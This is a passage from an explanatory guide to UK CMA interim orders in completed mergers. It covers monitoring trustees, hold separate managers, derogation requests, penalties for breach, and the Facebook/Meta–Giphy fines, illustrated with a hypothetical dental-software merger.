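A monitoring trustee checks whether the companies are obeying the order and reports to the CMA. At phase 1 the CMA requires a trustee only if it sees particular risks, such as substantial integration before the order, a suspected breach, or the target losing customers or staff. At phase 2 the CMA is likely to require one in every completed merger, unless the companies provide compelling evidence that there is little risk.

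The difference reflects the acquirer's incentives. An acquirer that expects to have to sell the target may gain more from facing a weaker competitor than it loses on the sale price. Even so, the trustee can arrive late. In its *Aramark / Entier merger inquiry*, the CMA made its order in March 2025, referred the case in August and provisionally found competition concerns in October, but did not direct the companies to appoint a trustee until November. For nearly eight months, it relied mainly on what the companies told it.

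Companies must appoint a trustee quickly once the CMA decides to require one. They typically have no more than one working day to comment on the proposal and another to comment on the draft directions. After the CMA issues the final directions, they have two working days to nominate a candidate and a reserve, and three more to appoint one. The CMA supplies a list of firms that do this work, but it interviews each nominee and must approve the terms of appointment. If the companies have not found a suitable trustee within those five working days, the CMA can choose one for them.

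The acquirer pays the trustee, so the CMA tries to protect the trustee's independence. Under the CMA's directions in *Completed acquisition by Facebook, Inc of Giphy, Inc* (2020), the trustee had to act on the CMA's behalf and owed its duty of care to the CMA. Facebook had to pay the trustee in a way that did not impede its independence, and could not see the trustee's communications with the CMA without the CMA's consent.

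Those directions also required Facebook and Giphy to give the trustee the access it reasonably needed to their staff, books, records and premises, although they could withhold legally privileged documents. The trustee could ask for emails and for information about calls and meetings within and between the two businesses. Every two weeks it had to state whether it thought the companies had complied, describe any remaining doubts, and report on Giphy's performance, including signs that its assets were deteriorating. If it reasonably suspected a breach, it had to tell the CMA immediately.

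A trustee can advise the companies on what the order means and help the CMA assess their requests, but only the CMA can grant a derogation. The CMA sometimes gives the trustee a role in the safeguards. In May 2026, after ordering Aramark to sell Entier, it allowed certain Aramark directors to see some of Entier's financial information. The CMA's *Derogation* (2026) required the trustee to review and approve the information before Entier shared it.

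### The hold separate manager

A trustee can report that a target is losing its independence, but cannot run it. The CMA can require a hold separate manager to run the target's daily business and answer to the CMA instead of the acquirer. It normally does so if too many of the target's managers have left, if those who remain have reasons to favour the acquirer, or if the acquirer has bought assets without the people who managed them.

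Giphy met the first two of these tests. The CMA's *Completed acquisition by Facebook, Inc of Giphy, Inc* (30 July 2020) explains that members of Giphy's senior management had left when the deal closed. Key employees had received rights to Facebook shares, and Giphy's staff had moved to Facebook employment contracts. Giphy's employees could therefore lose money if Giphy took business from Facebook.

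The CMA therefore required a manager to run Giphy as a viable business and make it compete actively with Facebook. The manager had to set up Giphy's own reporting and decision-making systems, secure the resources it needed, and give the CMA a compliance statement every two weeks. Facebook had to pay the manager but could not end the appointment without the CMA's agreement.

Even this manager could not reorganise Giphy freely. When Giphy wanted to change its internal reporting lines, the manager had to tell the CMA, which gave permission in its *Consent letter change in reporting lines*. In October 2021, more than a year after the manager's appointment, the CMA issued further instructions to secure compliance and keep Giphy trading (*Facebook GIPHY Directions*, 2021).

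The CMA typically considers suitable employees of the merging companies before looking outside. It weighs their experience and independence and the complexity of the job. Someone from the acquirer may have to promise not to return there if the CMA prohibits the merger. The CMA required outsiders for Giphy and for several veterinary practices bought by the Medivet group, but accepted existing employees in other cases, such as the toy maker VTech's takeover of LeapFrog. An insider would have been hard to justify at Giphy because of who had left and how Facebook was paying the remaining staff.

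These protections took time to put in place. The CMA made its order in June 2020 and then directed the companies to appoint a trustee by 26 June. It received the trustee's first report on 20 July and set a deadline of 7 August, 12 weeks after Facebook closed the deal, for appointing the manager.

### Alder and Birch in the first month

Suppose the CMA makes an order against Alder and Birch on Monday 2 February, a few weeks after Alder bought Birch. Birch's managing director has stayed on, and the CMA has not yet required a trustee. Both companies keep trading, and over the next four weeks their managers face some fairly ordinary decisions.

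| Decision | What the order means for it |
|---|---|
| Birch offers one of Alder's customers a lower price | It can go ahead. The CMA wants Birch to keep competing. |
| Birch fixes a bug and replaces a broken server | It can go ahead as routine maintenance. |
| Birch loses its largest customer | Nobody has broken the order, but the companies must tell the CMA. |
| Alder asks for Birch's total revenue to prepare group accounts | Birch can send the figure if this is strictly necessary and suitable safeguards are in place. |
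| Birch wants to replace its sales director, who has resigned | It can interview candidates, but needs consent before making a formal offer. |
| Alder wants to close its own support centre in Leeds | It needs consent, because the order protects Alder's business too. |
| Alder and Birch want to bid together for a large contract | They need consent, and the CMA would probably refuse. |

In the first week, Alder tells the CMA what it has already integrated. Its lawyers find that Alder's head of sales still has a copy of Birch's price list, which he received while Alder was considering the purchase. Alder removes his access, and the lawyers keep the only copy. Alder gives Birch's managing director written authority to run Birch and tells its own staff not to discuss customers with anyone there.

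Birch's sales director resigns on 11 February, and Birch reports it that day. The two chief executives list the resignation in their first compliance statements on 16 February. The CMA worries that Birch may now lose customers. After giving the companies a chance to comment, it issues directions on 19 February requiring a monitoring trustee, and Alder appoints one by 26 February.

The trustee asks for recent emails between the companies. In one, a Birch engineer sent a friend in Alder's sales team a list of contracts that are about to expire. Neither chief executive knew about the email, so both had signed their statements in good faith. The trustee tells the CMA at once, and the CMA can question the companies while most of the contracts are still running.

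Other breaches would be easier to spot. Dentists would notice if Alder put its logo on Birch's website, and Birch's managing director would notice if Alder cancelled the budget for the reminder service. But if the engineer had read the list to his friend over the phone, the trustee would have had no email to find. The CMA might have learned of the disclosure only if a dentist had complained that Alder's salesman knew when her contract with Birch ran out.

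## Derogations: permission to act despite the order

In the first month of their order, Alder and Birch needed the CMA's consent even for ordinary decisions such as closing a support centre and replacing a sales director. The CMA gives this consent in writing, through derogations, and large companies can need many of them. The CMA's case page, *Facebook, Inc (now Meta Platforms, Inc) / Giphy, Inc merger inquiry*, lists about 40 amendments and consents under the order in that case.

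### A full order first, exceptions later

The CMA uses its standard template for completed mergers because tailoring an order takes time, which an acquirer could use to integrate the businesses. To tailor an order properly, the CMA might have to understand both businesses, their markets, the practical effect of each clause and any other regulation that already restrains them. A standard order can take effect at once, and everyone knows what it covers.

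The CMA may lift the ban on integrating IT systems when it makes the order if the acquirer has bought none. If companies planning a merger approach it early enough, it may write a tailored order instead of using its template, as it did in the 2018 case of the airlines Aer Lingus and CityJet. It still expects the template plus derogations to be right in nearly all cases.

This sequence puts the burden of proof on the companies. The CMA needs little evidence to impose the order, but the companies must satisfy the CMA that release from any part of it is justified. The CAT endorsed this in 2020, reasoning that companies know far more about their businesses than the CMA does and cannot expect a derogation based only on their own assurances. If the CMA cannot clearly tell what effect a step would have, it is likely to refuse the request or delay its decision.

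It makes sense that the companies must justify a derogation, since they hold the information, but this means they bear the consequences of what the CMA does not yet know.

### Making a request

A company applies for a derogation in writing. The CMA expects it to identify the relevant clause, describe the proposed step in full, and explain why the step is needed, how urgent it is and why it would not be pre-emptive action. The company should also propose safeguards, show that the step would not be difficult or costly to reverse, and draft the consent letter it wants. The description must be specific. For example, a company that wants to start "integration planning" has to say which business functions the plans cover, what information staff would share and who would see it.

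The CMA prefers one comprehensive request to a series of small ones, which it says can hamper its investigation and delay the end of the order. Early in phase 1 it tends to grant only narrow derogations, matched closely to the evidence. It may decide faster and allow more complicated steps if a monitoring trustee is already in place.

Each request comes with a signed declaration that the information is true, correct and complete to the best of the signatory's knowledge. The signatory also acknowledges that knowingly or recklessly giving the CMA materially false or misleading information is a crime. If the information turns out to be materially incomplete, false or misleading, the CMA may refer the merger to phase 2 even after the normal deadline.

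The CMA can also use what it learns from a request when it assesses the merger. If Alder asks to lend Birch money and says Birch cannot survive alone, the CMA may want to test that claim when it considers how strong a competitor Birch would have been without the merger.

All derogations are in writing, and the CMA publishes them on the case page after giving the companies at least one working day to ask for redactions. A derogation is not retrospective, so the CMA can still act on an earlier breach. For example, Facebook accidentally left some subsidiaries off a list it had given the CMA. In its *Derogation Letter* of 16 March 2021, the CMA added them but warned that consent for any others Facebook had forgotten would apply only from the date the CMA gave it.

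### The three-part test

The CMA will typically refuse a request unless the company can show that the proposed step is:

- strictly necessary to safeguard the target's viability and ability to compete, where that is relevant;
- necessary before the CMA decides on the merger;
- clearly unlikely to have any impact on the CMA's ability to achieve effective remedies.

The words "where that is relevant" matter because many requests concern only the acquirer. For example, when Facebook wanted to move one of its own engineers to another project, it could not plausibly argue that Giphy's survival depended on the move. A company may also need a derogation to meet a legal obligation or to make the order work properly.

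Most requests based on convenience do not qualify, because the step must be necessary before the decision. If Alder could save money by moving Birch into its own offices, it can usually make the same saving after clearance.

Alder might argue that a step is harmless because the company can undo it if the CMA orders a sale. The CMA does not accept this as enough by itself, because undoing a step may not undo its effects. Suppose Alder asks to merge the two sales teams for three months and promises to separate them again if necessary. It could separate them in a day, but its salespeople would still know what Birch's customers pay, and dentists who bought software during those months would have had no rival quote to compare.

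### Requests the CMA usually grants

Suppose Birch's previous owner ran its payroll and will stop after the sale, so Alder offers to take it over. The CMA has generally allowed acquirers to provide essential services of this kind, including human resources, legal advice, insurance and access to group funding. In the PayPal case, for example, it let iZettle use PayPal's group funding and insurance.

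The CMA first asks why the target cannot manage without the acquirer. If Birch still has its own payroll staff, the CMA is unlikely to consent. If the previous owner's help is about to end, the CMA expects the companies to explore extending it before turning to the acquirer. It is also unlikely to let the acquirer take over the target's IT, sales, marketing or software development, because these affect how the target competes.

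The CMA sometimes lets an acquirer approve or veto the target's larger decisions, such as unbudgeted spending, contracts above a set value or contracts with unlimited liability. The acquirer must show that the target would rarely need its approval, perhaps by counting how many recent decisions would have required it. The person who gives or withholds approval cannot have a commercial or strategic role at the acquirer, cannot consult colleagues there about the decision, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The CMA must also be told in advance about any veto and the reasons for it.

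The CMA may also allow the acquirer limited financial oversight to check that the target remains viable. It normally restricts this to the summary figures that an acquirer may see under the order's confidentiality rules.

### Requests that need more evidence

A company may ask the CMA to release from the order parts of its business that are unrelated to the other company's. It must show that those parts share no staff, assets, customers, suppliers or unprotected IT systems with the part that stays under the order. The CMA granted such a release when Sony bought businesses from the music company Kobalt. Where competition is local, it has released individual sites that did not overlap, as in Pure Gym's purchase of gyms from LA Fitness. It sees a higher risk in releasing any part of the target, because the parts may depend on each other and a later buyer may need them all.

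Businesses outside the UK raise similar problems. If Alder's Canadian product for vets used the same code and engineers as its British product for dentists, the CMA would be slow to release the Canadian product from the order. Requests to release foreign businesses become easier to grant as the investigation advances, because the CMA learns which foreign operations matter to the UK and which could form part of a remedy. In one case, it let named employees of a target's UK business work on foreign markets, provided they signed non-disclosure agreements and the work did not affect the target's UK products.

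The CMA is particularly wary of letting the acquirer's employees replace key staff at the target. Even if the newcomers cut contact with their old colleagues, they know how the acquirer does business and may hope to return. The companies must therefore show that they tried to keep the original staff and could not fill the jobs from within the target or by hiring externally. Even then, the CMA is unlikely to let someone from the acquirer take over an important commercial job. When a company plans a series of staff changes in its own business, the CMA may cover them all in one derogation, on conditions such as promptly appointing qualified replacements.

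### Requests the CMA usually refuses

Some requests would defeat the purpose of the order. In most cases, the CMA would refuse to let the companies:

- move the target's sales team to the acquirer, or let the acquirer negotiate for the target;
- use joint branding or marketing;
- discontinue products that overlap, or close the teams and factories behind them;
- give the acquirer's staff seats on the target's board, or even the right to observe its meetings;
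- sign new commercial agreements with each other, or amend existing ones;
- pursue early "synergies", meaning savings or extra revenue from combining the businesses, unless these are strictly necessary to keep the target competitive.

The CMA may allow even these steps if the target is in severe financial difficulty, or if the acquirer has bought assets that cannot operate as a business on their own. Without this exception, the order could destroy the competitor it is meant to preserve. The CMA may let the acquirer control the target's commercial policy directly, or appoint an independent manager. If Birch were about to run out of cash, Alder would have to prove that its intervention was strictly necessary and consider whether something less damaging to competition would work. The CMA would probably require intense monitoring, and might ask Alder to explain any refusal to pay for something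 Birch wanted.

### How Facebook won its release piece by piece

The consent letters in the Giphy case show how derogations work for a very large acquirer. They predate the current guidance, but the CMA was already asking for the same kinds of evidence and assurance.

Facebook sent its first urgent requests on 10 June 2020, the day after the order, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2020). They included "carve-outs" that would have freed Facebook itself from certain duties. The CMA refused these, and Facebook failed to win them in court that November. Facebook began a new series of submissions on 23 November, ten days after the judgment.

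The CMA first released subsidiaries that were dormant, were holding companies or had no connection with GIFs, the short animations that Giphy supplies. It had used a formal information notice to make Facebook identify them. Its *Derogation Letter* (2020) of 22 December covered only the subsidiaries on an attached list, and Facebook could not transfer any GIF-related work to them.

Facebook's data centres were a harder case, because Giphy's source code had moved onto Facebook's systems before the order. In a letter of 8 February 2021, the CMA released them on condition that Facebook kept the code separate, gave it to no third party and remained able to remove it "entirely and permanently". In a letter of 24 February, the CMA released entertainment and local marketing subsidiaries whose GIF-related work was minor, but Facebook had to keep funding that work in line with its pre-merger budget.

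The CMA granted the broadest release on 29 June 2021, more than a year after the order. Facebook wanted its duties on organisation, assets, and goods and services to apply only to procuring and supplying GIFs and stickers. The CMA's *Derogation Letter* of that date limited those duties to a broader set of "GIF-related activities", which included development and back-office work and covered emojis, images and video clips. It also limited the duties on key staff and reporting to these activities.

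Facebook had no GIF division and no employees who worked only on GIFs, so the CMA could not keep one department under the order and release the rest. It prohibited restructuring or asset sales anywhere in Facebook that could harm GIF-related activities. It also barred Facebook from degrading the connections through which outside suppliers delivered GIFs to its apps, and from integrating Giphy any further. The key staff rules now applied only to people on an agreed list. If anyone else took on work with a material effect on GIF-related activities, the CMA would add that person and their direct manager to the list.

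### Small requests and long waits

Before that release, Facebook needed consent for very small changes. In a letter of 9 March 2021, the CMA allowed one partnership manager to report to a different boss. The manager's job stayed the same, and both bosses reported to the same person. In further letters, the CMA let a software engineer move to another project on 7 May and approved another internal move on 17 June.

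In its letters of 28 May, 4 June and 11 June, the CMA also approved arrangements to cover for departing employees, on nearly the same conditions each time. Facebook had to represent that the successors were capable, ensure a smooth handover, make no other staff changes as a result, and avoid any integration with Giphy.

Product launches needed consent too, even when Facebook described them as ordinary business. In a letter of 21 April, the CMA allowed a public test of a Messenger feature because the feature would not connect to GIFs from outside suppliers. In a letter of 20 May, it let Facebook launch an experimental app that used Giphy's public interface, after Facebook confirmed that any other company could connect in the same way and that Giphy would not have to do anything. On 15 September, the CMA approved a feature that used Giphy's content under an existing agreement, and on 5 October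 it approved public testing of a feature on Facebook Lite, a version of the app that uses less data.

The letters give the dates of the submissions behind them, so it is possible to see how long Facebook and Giphy waited.

| Date of consent | Request | Days since first submission | Days since last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2020 | Release unconnected subsidiaries | 29 | 0 |
| 8 February 2021 | Release data centres | 77 | 11 |
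| 11 February 2021 | Change reporting lines within Giphy temporarily | 2 | 2 |
| 24 February 2021 | Release entertainment and marketing subsidiaries | 93 | 40 |
| 9 March 2021 | Give one Facebook manager a new boss | 12 | 11 |
| 20 May 2021 | Launch an app connected to Giphy | 9 | 3 |
| 11 June 2021 | Reassign a departing employee's duties | 1 | 1 |
| 17 June 2021 | Move an employee to another team | 20 | 7 |
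| 29 June 2021 | Limit the main duties to GIF-related activities | 218 | 47 |
| 15 September 2021 | Add a feature that uses Giphy's content | 103 | 22 |
| 5 October 2021 | Develop and test a Facebook Lite feature | 46 | 25 |

Across these letters and the five others described above, the CMA gave half its consents within 17 days of the first submission. It could move quickly when it had to. Two of the three departing employees were due to leave on the day it gave consent, and the third a few days later. The CMA answered Giphy in two days, after the hold separate manager reported that the company was short of staff.

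The dates do not show who caused the longer delays. Facebook made eight submissions for the June release, the last on 13 May, and the CMA may have been waiting for evidence during some of the 218 days. The CMA also granted several partial releases in the meantime. Still, it took nearly seven weeks to reply after the last submission, and a wait of 103 days for one new feature burdens a company that updates its apps constantly.

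### What law firms dislike about the process

Law firms that advise merging companies have raised these problems in two consultations. The CMA also replied to the 2021 complaints about worldwide orders by pointing out that most other jurisdictions impose a blanket standstill on the mergers they investigate. That comparison is fair for the system as a whole, but it does little to help a company waiting for a particular derogation.

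The CMA consulted again in August and September 2024 and received eight responses, according to its *Summary of responses to the consultation*. Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer's *Response to the CMA's Consultation on Draft Updated Mergers Guidance Documents* (2024) reported that the CMA answered some derogation requests within hours and others only after weeks. The firm asked what determined the speed, since a target that needs money or operational help may not be able to wait. The final guidance encourages early, well-evidenced requests but sets no deadline for the CMA's reply.

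Freshfields also argued that keeping a target in business should sometimes take priority over keeping it separate, because many companies agree to a takeover when they need support. The CMA kept its rule that complying with one duty does not excuse breaching the other, but a company can cite the target's need for support as a reason for a derogation.

Clifford Chance, another law firm, objected that one working day was rarely enough for an international group to gather evidence about its overseas companies. It also questioned why a company needs consent to hire key staff, arguing that new staff can only make a business more competitive. The final guidance kept both rules.

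Clifford Chance's argument about hiring goes too far, because an acquirer could fill a job at the target with someone loyal to itself. But the firm also asked the CMA to consider exempting like-for-like replacements who had not worked for the other merging company. The repetitive conditions in Facebook's staff letters suggest that the CMA could handle many such changes by requiring notice instead of prior consent. Freshfields proposed a smaller improvement, which was to state in the guidance that the CMA can approve hiring an unnamed but qualified candidate, as the firm said it already sometimes did. Without such approval, a company has to apply again if its chosen candidate turns down the job.

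Freshfields also complained that the CMA published derogations in large batches, sometimes months after granting them. The Giphy case page supports this. The CMA posted six consents on 24 June 2021 and nine more on 22 June 2023, the day before the sale of Giphy closed. Late publication also affects companies in other cases, because the CMA recommends its published letters as a guide to the safeguards it may require.

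## Penalties for breach and the Meta/Giphy fine

A company that takes a forbidden step without a derogation risks a fine, even if the CMA would have granted the derogation. The largest fine so far is the £50.5 million the CMA imposed on Facebook, now Meta, in 2021. Nearly all of it was because Facebook refused for about a year to report fully on what it was doing.

### The power to fine

The CMA can fine anyone who fails to comply with an interim measure "without reasonable excuse". Section 94A of the Enterprise Act originally gave it this power, but only for a single fixed sum. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 introduced section 94AA, which now contains the power, and section 94AB, which sets the limits. The CMA can now impose a fixed penalty, a daily penalty or both. Its CMA guidance on interim measures gives these maximums:

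| Who broke the order | Fixed penalty | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who owns or controls an enterprise | 5% of worldwide turnover | 5% of daily worldwide turnover |
| Anyone else | £30,000 | £15,000 |

Suppose Alder, the dental software company, has a worldwide turnover of £20 million. Its fixed penalty could reach £1 million and its daily penalty about £2,700, so a full year of daily penalties could add another £1 million. Under the old law, Alder's maximum fine did not rise with the length of the breach. The CMA could take the length into account within that limit, but it could not add a set amount for each extra day.

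The lower caps are needed because the CMA can also give directions to individuals, such as the holder of a particular post in a company. They may own no business, in which case a penalty of 5% of turnover would be zero.

Knowingly or recklessly giving the CMA materially false or misleading information is a crime punishable by a fine, up to two years' imprisonment, or both. Since the 2024 Act, the CMA can also impose its own penalty for false or misleading information supplied without reasonable excuse, and it does not have to prove what the person knew.

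### What counts as an excuse

The Act does not define "reasonable excuse". Under the policy it applied to Facebook, the CMA considers whether the failure resulted from a significant and genuinely unforeseeable or unusual event, or from something beyond the company's control. The company has to produce the evidence, and the excuse must be objectively reasonable. If a cyberattack shut down Alder's systems on the day a compliance statement was due, Alder might have an excuse for sending it late. A sincere belief that the order was too broad would not be enough.

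Nor does the CMA have to show that a breach did any damage. Failing to comply is enough for a fine.

The defence is narrow, as Electro Rent's case shows. During phase 2 of the CMA's inquiry into its purchase of Microlease, Electro Rent gave notice to end the lease on its only UK premises without the CMA's consent. The CMA fined it £100,000 in June 2018, and Electro Rent appealed to the CAT.

Electro Rent argued that it had good commercial reasons for ending the lease, and that its UK business might appeal more to buyers who did not want the premises. It had also approached the monitoring trustee beforehand, had not meant to break the order, and had taken steps to put things right. In February 2019 the CAT rejected the appeal. It held that Electro Rent's commercial reasons were irrelevant, because the decision belonged to the CMA. Electro Rent had not briefed the trustee properly, and even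 a full briefing would not have been enough, since only the CMA could consent.

This is hard on a company that thought it had checked, but treating a trustee's silence as permission would give companies a reason to take awkward questions to the trustee, whom the acquirer pays, and to word them as vaguely as possible. The CMA fined Electro Rent a further £200,000 the day after the judgment.

### How the CMA sets the amount

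The CMA does not use a formula for these fines. It first sends the company a provisional decision and considers the reply, then weighs the circumstances "in the round". The main ones are:

- whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and whether the company tried to conceal it;
- whether the company carried on after learning of the problem;
- whether senior managers were involved;
- what the company gained, and how far the breach harmed or delayed the investigation;
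- whether the company has broken other requirements;
- how large and how rich the company is.

The CMA considers a company's size when setting a penalty, because a fine that would deter a small company may not deter a large one. It looks at profits and net assets as well as turnover.

Facebook called its proposed fine "entirely arbitrary" because the CMA had not explained how it reached the figure. The CMA replied, drawing on an earlier CAT ruling, that judgements about deterrence and proportionality do not lend themselves to elaborate explanation. Facebook's complaint has some merit. The decision discusses each factor at length over more than 100 pages, but a reader could not work out from it why the fine was £50 million rather than £30 million or £100 million. But a published tariff would let a company calculate the fine for a breach in advance and decide whether it was worth paying.

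### A year of qualified statements

The June 2020 order required Facebook to certify its compliance every two weeks. The CMA agreed that Facebook's acting chief compliance officer could sign in place of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Each signed statement came with a letter from Facebook's outside lawyers, Latham & Watkins, which limited what the statement covered.

The order forbade changes to key staff across the whole business, but Facebook confirmed only that there had been no changes among its senior officers and the heads of Instagram and WhatsApp. It reported business interruptions and other important developments only for its main services or for the supply of GIFs. From December 2020 it applied several of the duties only to "GIF-related activities", which it defined more narrowly than the CMA did. Facebook had asked for exemptions the day after the order, and it behaved as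 if the CMA had already granted them.

The CMA had not granted the derogations Facebook requested because it lacked the information to assess them. On 12 June 2020 it asked Facebook to submit a request with full details and evidence, and it asked again on 22 June and 2 July. Facebook replied on 23 July that it had no further information to provide. Facebook was also late in answering formal questions about the merger, and three times the CMA had to stop the four-month clock for referring the case.

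Facebook must have known that the CMA objected to its statements. The CMA raised its objections by email on 9 July 2020, after the second statement, and again by letter on 7 August. It warned on 11 December, and again on 6 January 2021, that Facebook might be in breach. By then the CAT had also criticised Facebook's approach, and the Court of Appeal did so in May 2021.

In July 2020 the monitoring trustee suggested that Facebook work out which changes would matter, so that the company could sign an unqualified statement without checking every part of its business. On a call at the end of that month, Facebook told the trustee that it would keep qualifying its statements and "push the CMA on this point". In September the trustee reported that Facebook's compliance checks covered less of the business than the order did, which also limited what the trustee could monitor.

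Facebook sent 27 qualified statements in all. It stopped after 29 June 2021, when the CMA released most of Facebook's business from the main duties. Three days later, the CMA wrote to say it was considering a fine.

### What the CMA learned too late

Two episodes show what the CMA could miss when Facebook decided for itself what to report. In the first, GIFs from Tenor, Facebook's only GIF supplier besides Giphy, disappeared from Facebook Messenger worldwide for considerably longer than 24 hours. Facebook's compliance statements for the period reported no material developments.

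The CMA found out about the outage four months later, on 22 January 2021, from an economic paper that Facebook had submitted. The paper used the outage as a natural experiment. When Tenor's GIFs vanished, users sent about as many extra GIFs from Giphy, which Facebook offered as evidence that people could easily switch between the two. Giphy, which Facebook now owned, had therefore gained from its rival's failure. The CMA complained that it had been unable to investigate at the time. It did not find that Facebook had caused the outage or gained a lasting advantage from it.

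Facebook also replaced its chief compliance officer twice without the CMA's consent. The officer was responsible for making sure that Facebook obeyed the order. The acting officer moved to another job on 21 December 2020, and the CMA learned of it on 6 January, when Facebook asked for someone else to sign the statements. The CMA replied the same day that Facebook should have sought a derogation. A permanent officer joined on 8 February, and the CMA found out on 3 March.

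### Facebook's defence

Facebook argued that it could not honestly have signed an unqualified statement. It had about 50,000 employees, most of whom had nothing to do with Giphy, and it estimated that the order's definition of key staff could cover 12,000 of them. It had told the CMA what it was leaving out, and it thought the CMA was punishing it for admitting that full compliance was impossible.

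The compliance officer might have risked prosecution if she had signed an unqualified statement that she could not check. But Facebook could have supplied the evidence for a derogation much sooner than it did. In its letter of December 2020, the CMA also offered a stopgap, under which Facebook would list what it had done since June that fell under the order's main duties and related to GIFs, using the CMA's definition. Facebook instead continued to qualify its statements.

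Facebook also argued that the release of June 2021 proved it right, because the CMA had accepted nearly the same limits. The CMA replied that its definition of GIF-related activities was much wider than Facebook's, and that the agreed list of key staff included the chief compliance officer, whom Facebook had left out. It added that permission given in June 2021 could not excuse what Facebook had done in 2020. The CMA is right about the law. The size of the release does suggest that much of what Facebook left out had little to do with Giphy, but nobody outside Facebook could tell which parts.

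Facebook also complained that the CMA had treated other technology companies more gently. It said the CMA had relaxed the same duties within four days when Amazon was buying a stake in the delivery company Deliveroo. The CMA answered that Amazon was buying a minority stake, had not yet closed the deal and had integrated nothing, whereas Facebook had absorbed much of Giphy before the order.

Facebook made three further arguments:

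- **The law was unclear.** Facebook maintained that only the Court of Appeal's judgment had made clear that the CMA's power was limited to actions connected with the merger. The CMA replied that nobody had ever disputed this, and that Facebook could not rely on its own misreading of the Act.
- **The CMA was slow.** Facebook wanted the CMA to disregard the months it had spent considering the revised request of November 2020. The CMA blamed incomplete and changing submissions, and pointed out that Facebook had been qualifying its statements since June.
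- **Nobody had been harmed.** Facebook insisted that it had kept Giphy separate, paid to support it and cooperated with the trustee. The CMA replied that the order required all of this anyway.

### Fifty million pounds for withholding information

On 20 October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50 million for the qualified statements and £500,000 for the changes of compliance officer. It imposed no fine for the Tenor outage, which it regarded as an example of the same reporting failure. In its press release, the CMA called the breach deliberate and said it was the first time a company had consciously refused to report everything an order required.

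The CMA fined Facebook because, for a year, it could not tell whether large parts of the company were obeying the order. The fine was not for integrating Giphy. Facebook had done much of the integration before the order, when it was lawful, and the decision did not find that Facebook had secretly gone any further. The CMA also did not rely on any actual damage to its investigation of the merger or to a possible remedy.

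A heavy fine for refusing to report makes sense even without proof of other harm. If the penalty for refusing were lower than the penalty for an admitted breach, a company that had breached the order would refuse. The CMA would then have to discover the breach itself, and the trustee would have the same incomplete information.

In setting the fine, the CMA counted against Facebook that the breach was intentional, that it continued despite the warnings, and that senior officers had approved it. It also took into account that the breach had saved Facebook the work of full compliance and taken up the CMA's time. The CMA accepted that Facebook had not tried to conceal its conduct, but found no mitigating factors. It did not class the breach as the most serious kind. It considered a higher percentage of turnover but decided that £50 million was enough.

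### A second fine for Meta

Facebook changed its name to Meta on 28 October 2021. On 4 February 2022 the CMA fined it another £1.5 million under the same order, because three key employees had left and colleagues had taken over their work before Meta told the CMA. The CMA's *Completed acquisition by Meta Platforms, Inc. of GIPHY, Inc* (2022) explains that Meta could not argue this time that the definition of key staff was vague, because all three were on the short list of key staff it had agreed with the CMA in June 2021.

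The second failure arose because human resources staff, line managers and the departing employees had not told Meta's compliance team about the departures. The team informed the CMA once it knew. The trustee had recommended tighter controls, but Meta adopted them only after reporting the departures. The CMA had proposed a fine of £5 million but reduced it after new evidence from Meta persuaded it that the company had not shown the same disregard for the order as before.

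The CMA first wrote to Meta about the departures on 11 October 2021, nine days before it imposed the £50.5 million fine, so the second fine is not evidence that the first failed to deter Meta. But Meta's controls were still weak when it knew that a large fine was possible, since the CMA had warned it in July that failing to report changes in key staff could be a breach.

### The other fines

The guidance of January 2025 lists most of the fines below. Meta's second fine is missing from it.

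| Date | Company | Business it was acquiring | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Electro Rent | Microlease and Test Equipment Asset Management | £100,000 |
| December 2018 | European Metal Recycling | Metal & Waste Recycling | £300,000 |
| February 2019 | Electro Rent | Microlease and Test Equipment Asset Management | £200,000 |
| March 2019 | Vanilla Group | Washstation | £120,000 |
| August 2021 | ION | Broadway Technology | £325,000 |
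| October 2021 | Facebook | Giphy | £50.5 million |
| February 2022 | Meta | Giphy | £1.5 million |
| December 2023 | Copart | Hills Motors | £2.5 million |

The list leaves out other cases too. In September 2019 the CMA issued a penalty notice to PayPal, which had bought iZettle. A footnote in *CMA announces fine for breaching an order to hold separate* (2021), by the law firm Skadden, mentions another, issued to Nicholls' (Fuel Oils) in June 2019. *CMA levies record fine on Facebook for deliberate breach*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the record before Facebook's fine as £325,000, so neither of these fines can have been larger. In February 2022 the CMA fined the retailers JD Sports and Footasylum nearly £5 million between them for breaches that included sharing commercially sensitive information.

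The CMA cites the Vanilla case when it tells companies to keep documents about their compliance, because deleting relevant evidence may make a breach more serious.

### Do the fines deter?

The CMA set Facebook's £50.5 million fine to deter both Facebook and other companies. Whether the fine was large enough depends on what one compares it with.

| Comparison | Facebook's figure | The fine as a share |
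|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover in 2019 | £55.4 billion | 0.09% |
| Maximum fine (5% of turnover) | £2.77 billion | 1.8% |
| Operating profit in 2019 | £19.4 billion | 0.26% |
| Cash price of Giphy | $315 million (about £247 million) | 20% |

The £50.5 million fine was small relative to Facebook's revenue, equal to about eight hours of it. The same share of Alder's £20 million turnover would be about £18,000, less than a year's pay for one junior employee. But a manager deciding how to handle the Giphy purchase might compare the fine with the price of Giphy. The fine added 20% to that price, which is a lot to pay to avoid paperwork. Facebook used this comparison to argue that the fine was disproportionate.

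Deterrence depends mostly on how much a company gains from a breach and how likely the CMA is to detect it. The CMA decided that Facebook had gained by doing less compliance work, but did not estimate the savings. Detection was certain because Facebook's lawyers described the gaps in every letter. A company that quietly integrated a rival might gain far more and have a fair chance of escaping detection, so a fine of 0.09% of turnover would deter it much less.

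Past fines are only limited evidence of whether penalties deter breaches. The CMA imposed at least seven between June 2018 and August 2021, none above £325,000, and companies kept breaking orders. This suggests that small fines were not enough, and the CMA had warned after the Electro Rent case that it would impose larger ones if necessary. It has since fined several companies millions of pounds, but nobody can count the breaches those fines prevented. Facebook's behaviour does not settle the question either, because it stopped qualifying its statements when it got its derogation, almost four months before the fine.

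The daily penalty could influence a company's decision to comply more than another large fixed fine would. Based on its 2019 turnover, Facebook would have faced a maximum of about £7.6 million a day. At that rate, a week of qualified statements would have cost it more than the CMA fined it for the whole year.

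## How the courts review a freeze

A company that thinks the CMA has frozen too much of its business, or has wrongly withheld a derogation, can challenge it in court. Facebook did so in August 2020, more than a year before its £50.5 million fine. It lost in the CAT that November and in the Court of Appeal in May 2021. The CAT's ruling was its first substantive judgment on derogations from IEOs, according to a note from the barristers at Brick Court Chambers, *Competition Appeal Tribunal issues first substantive ruling on CMA assessment* (2020).

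### What the tribunal can ask

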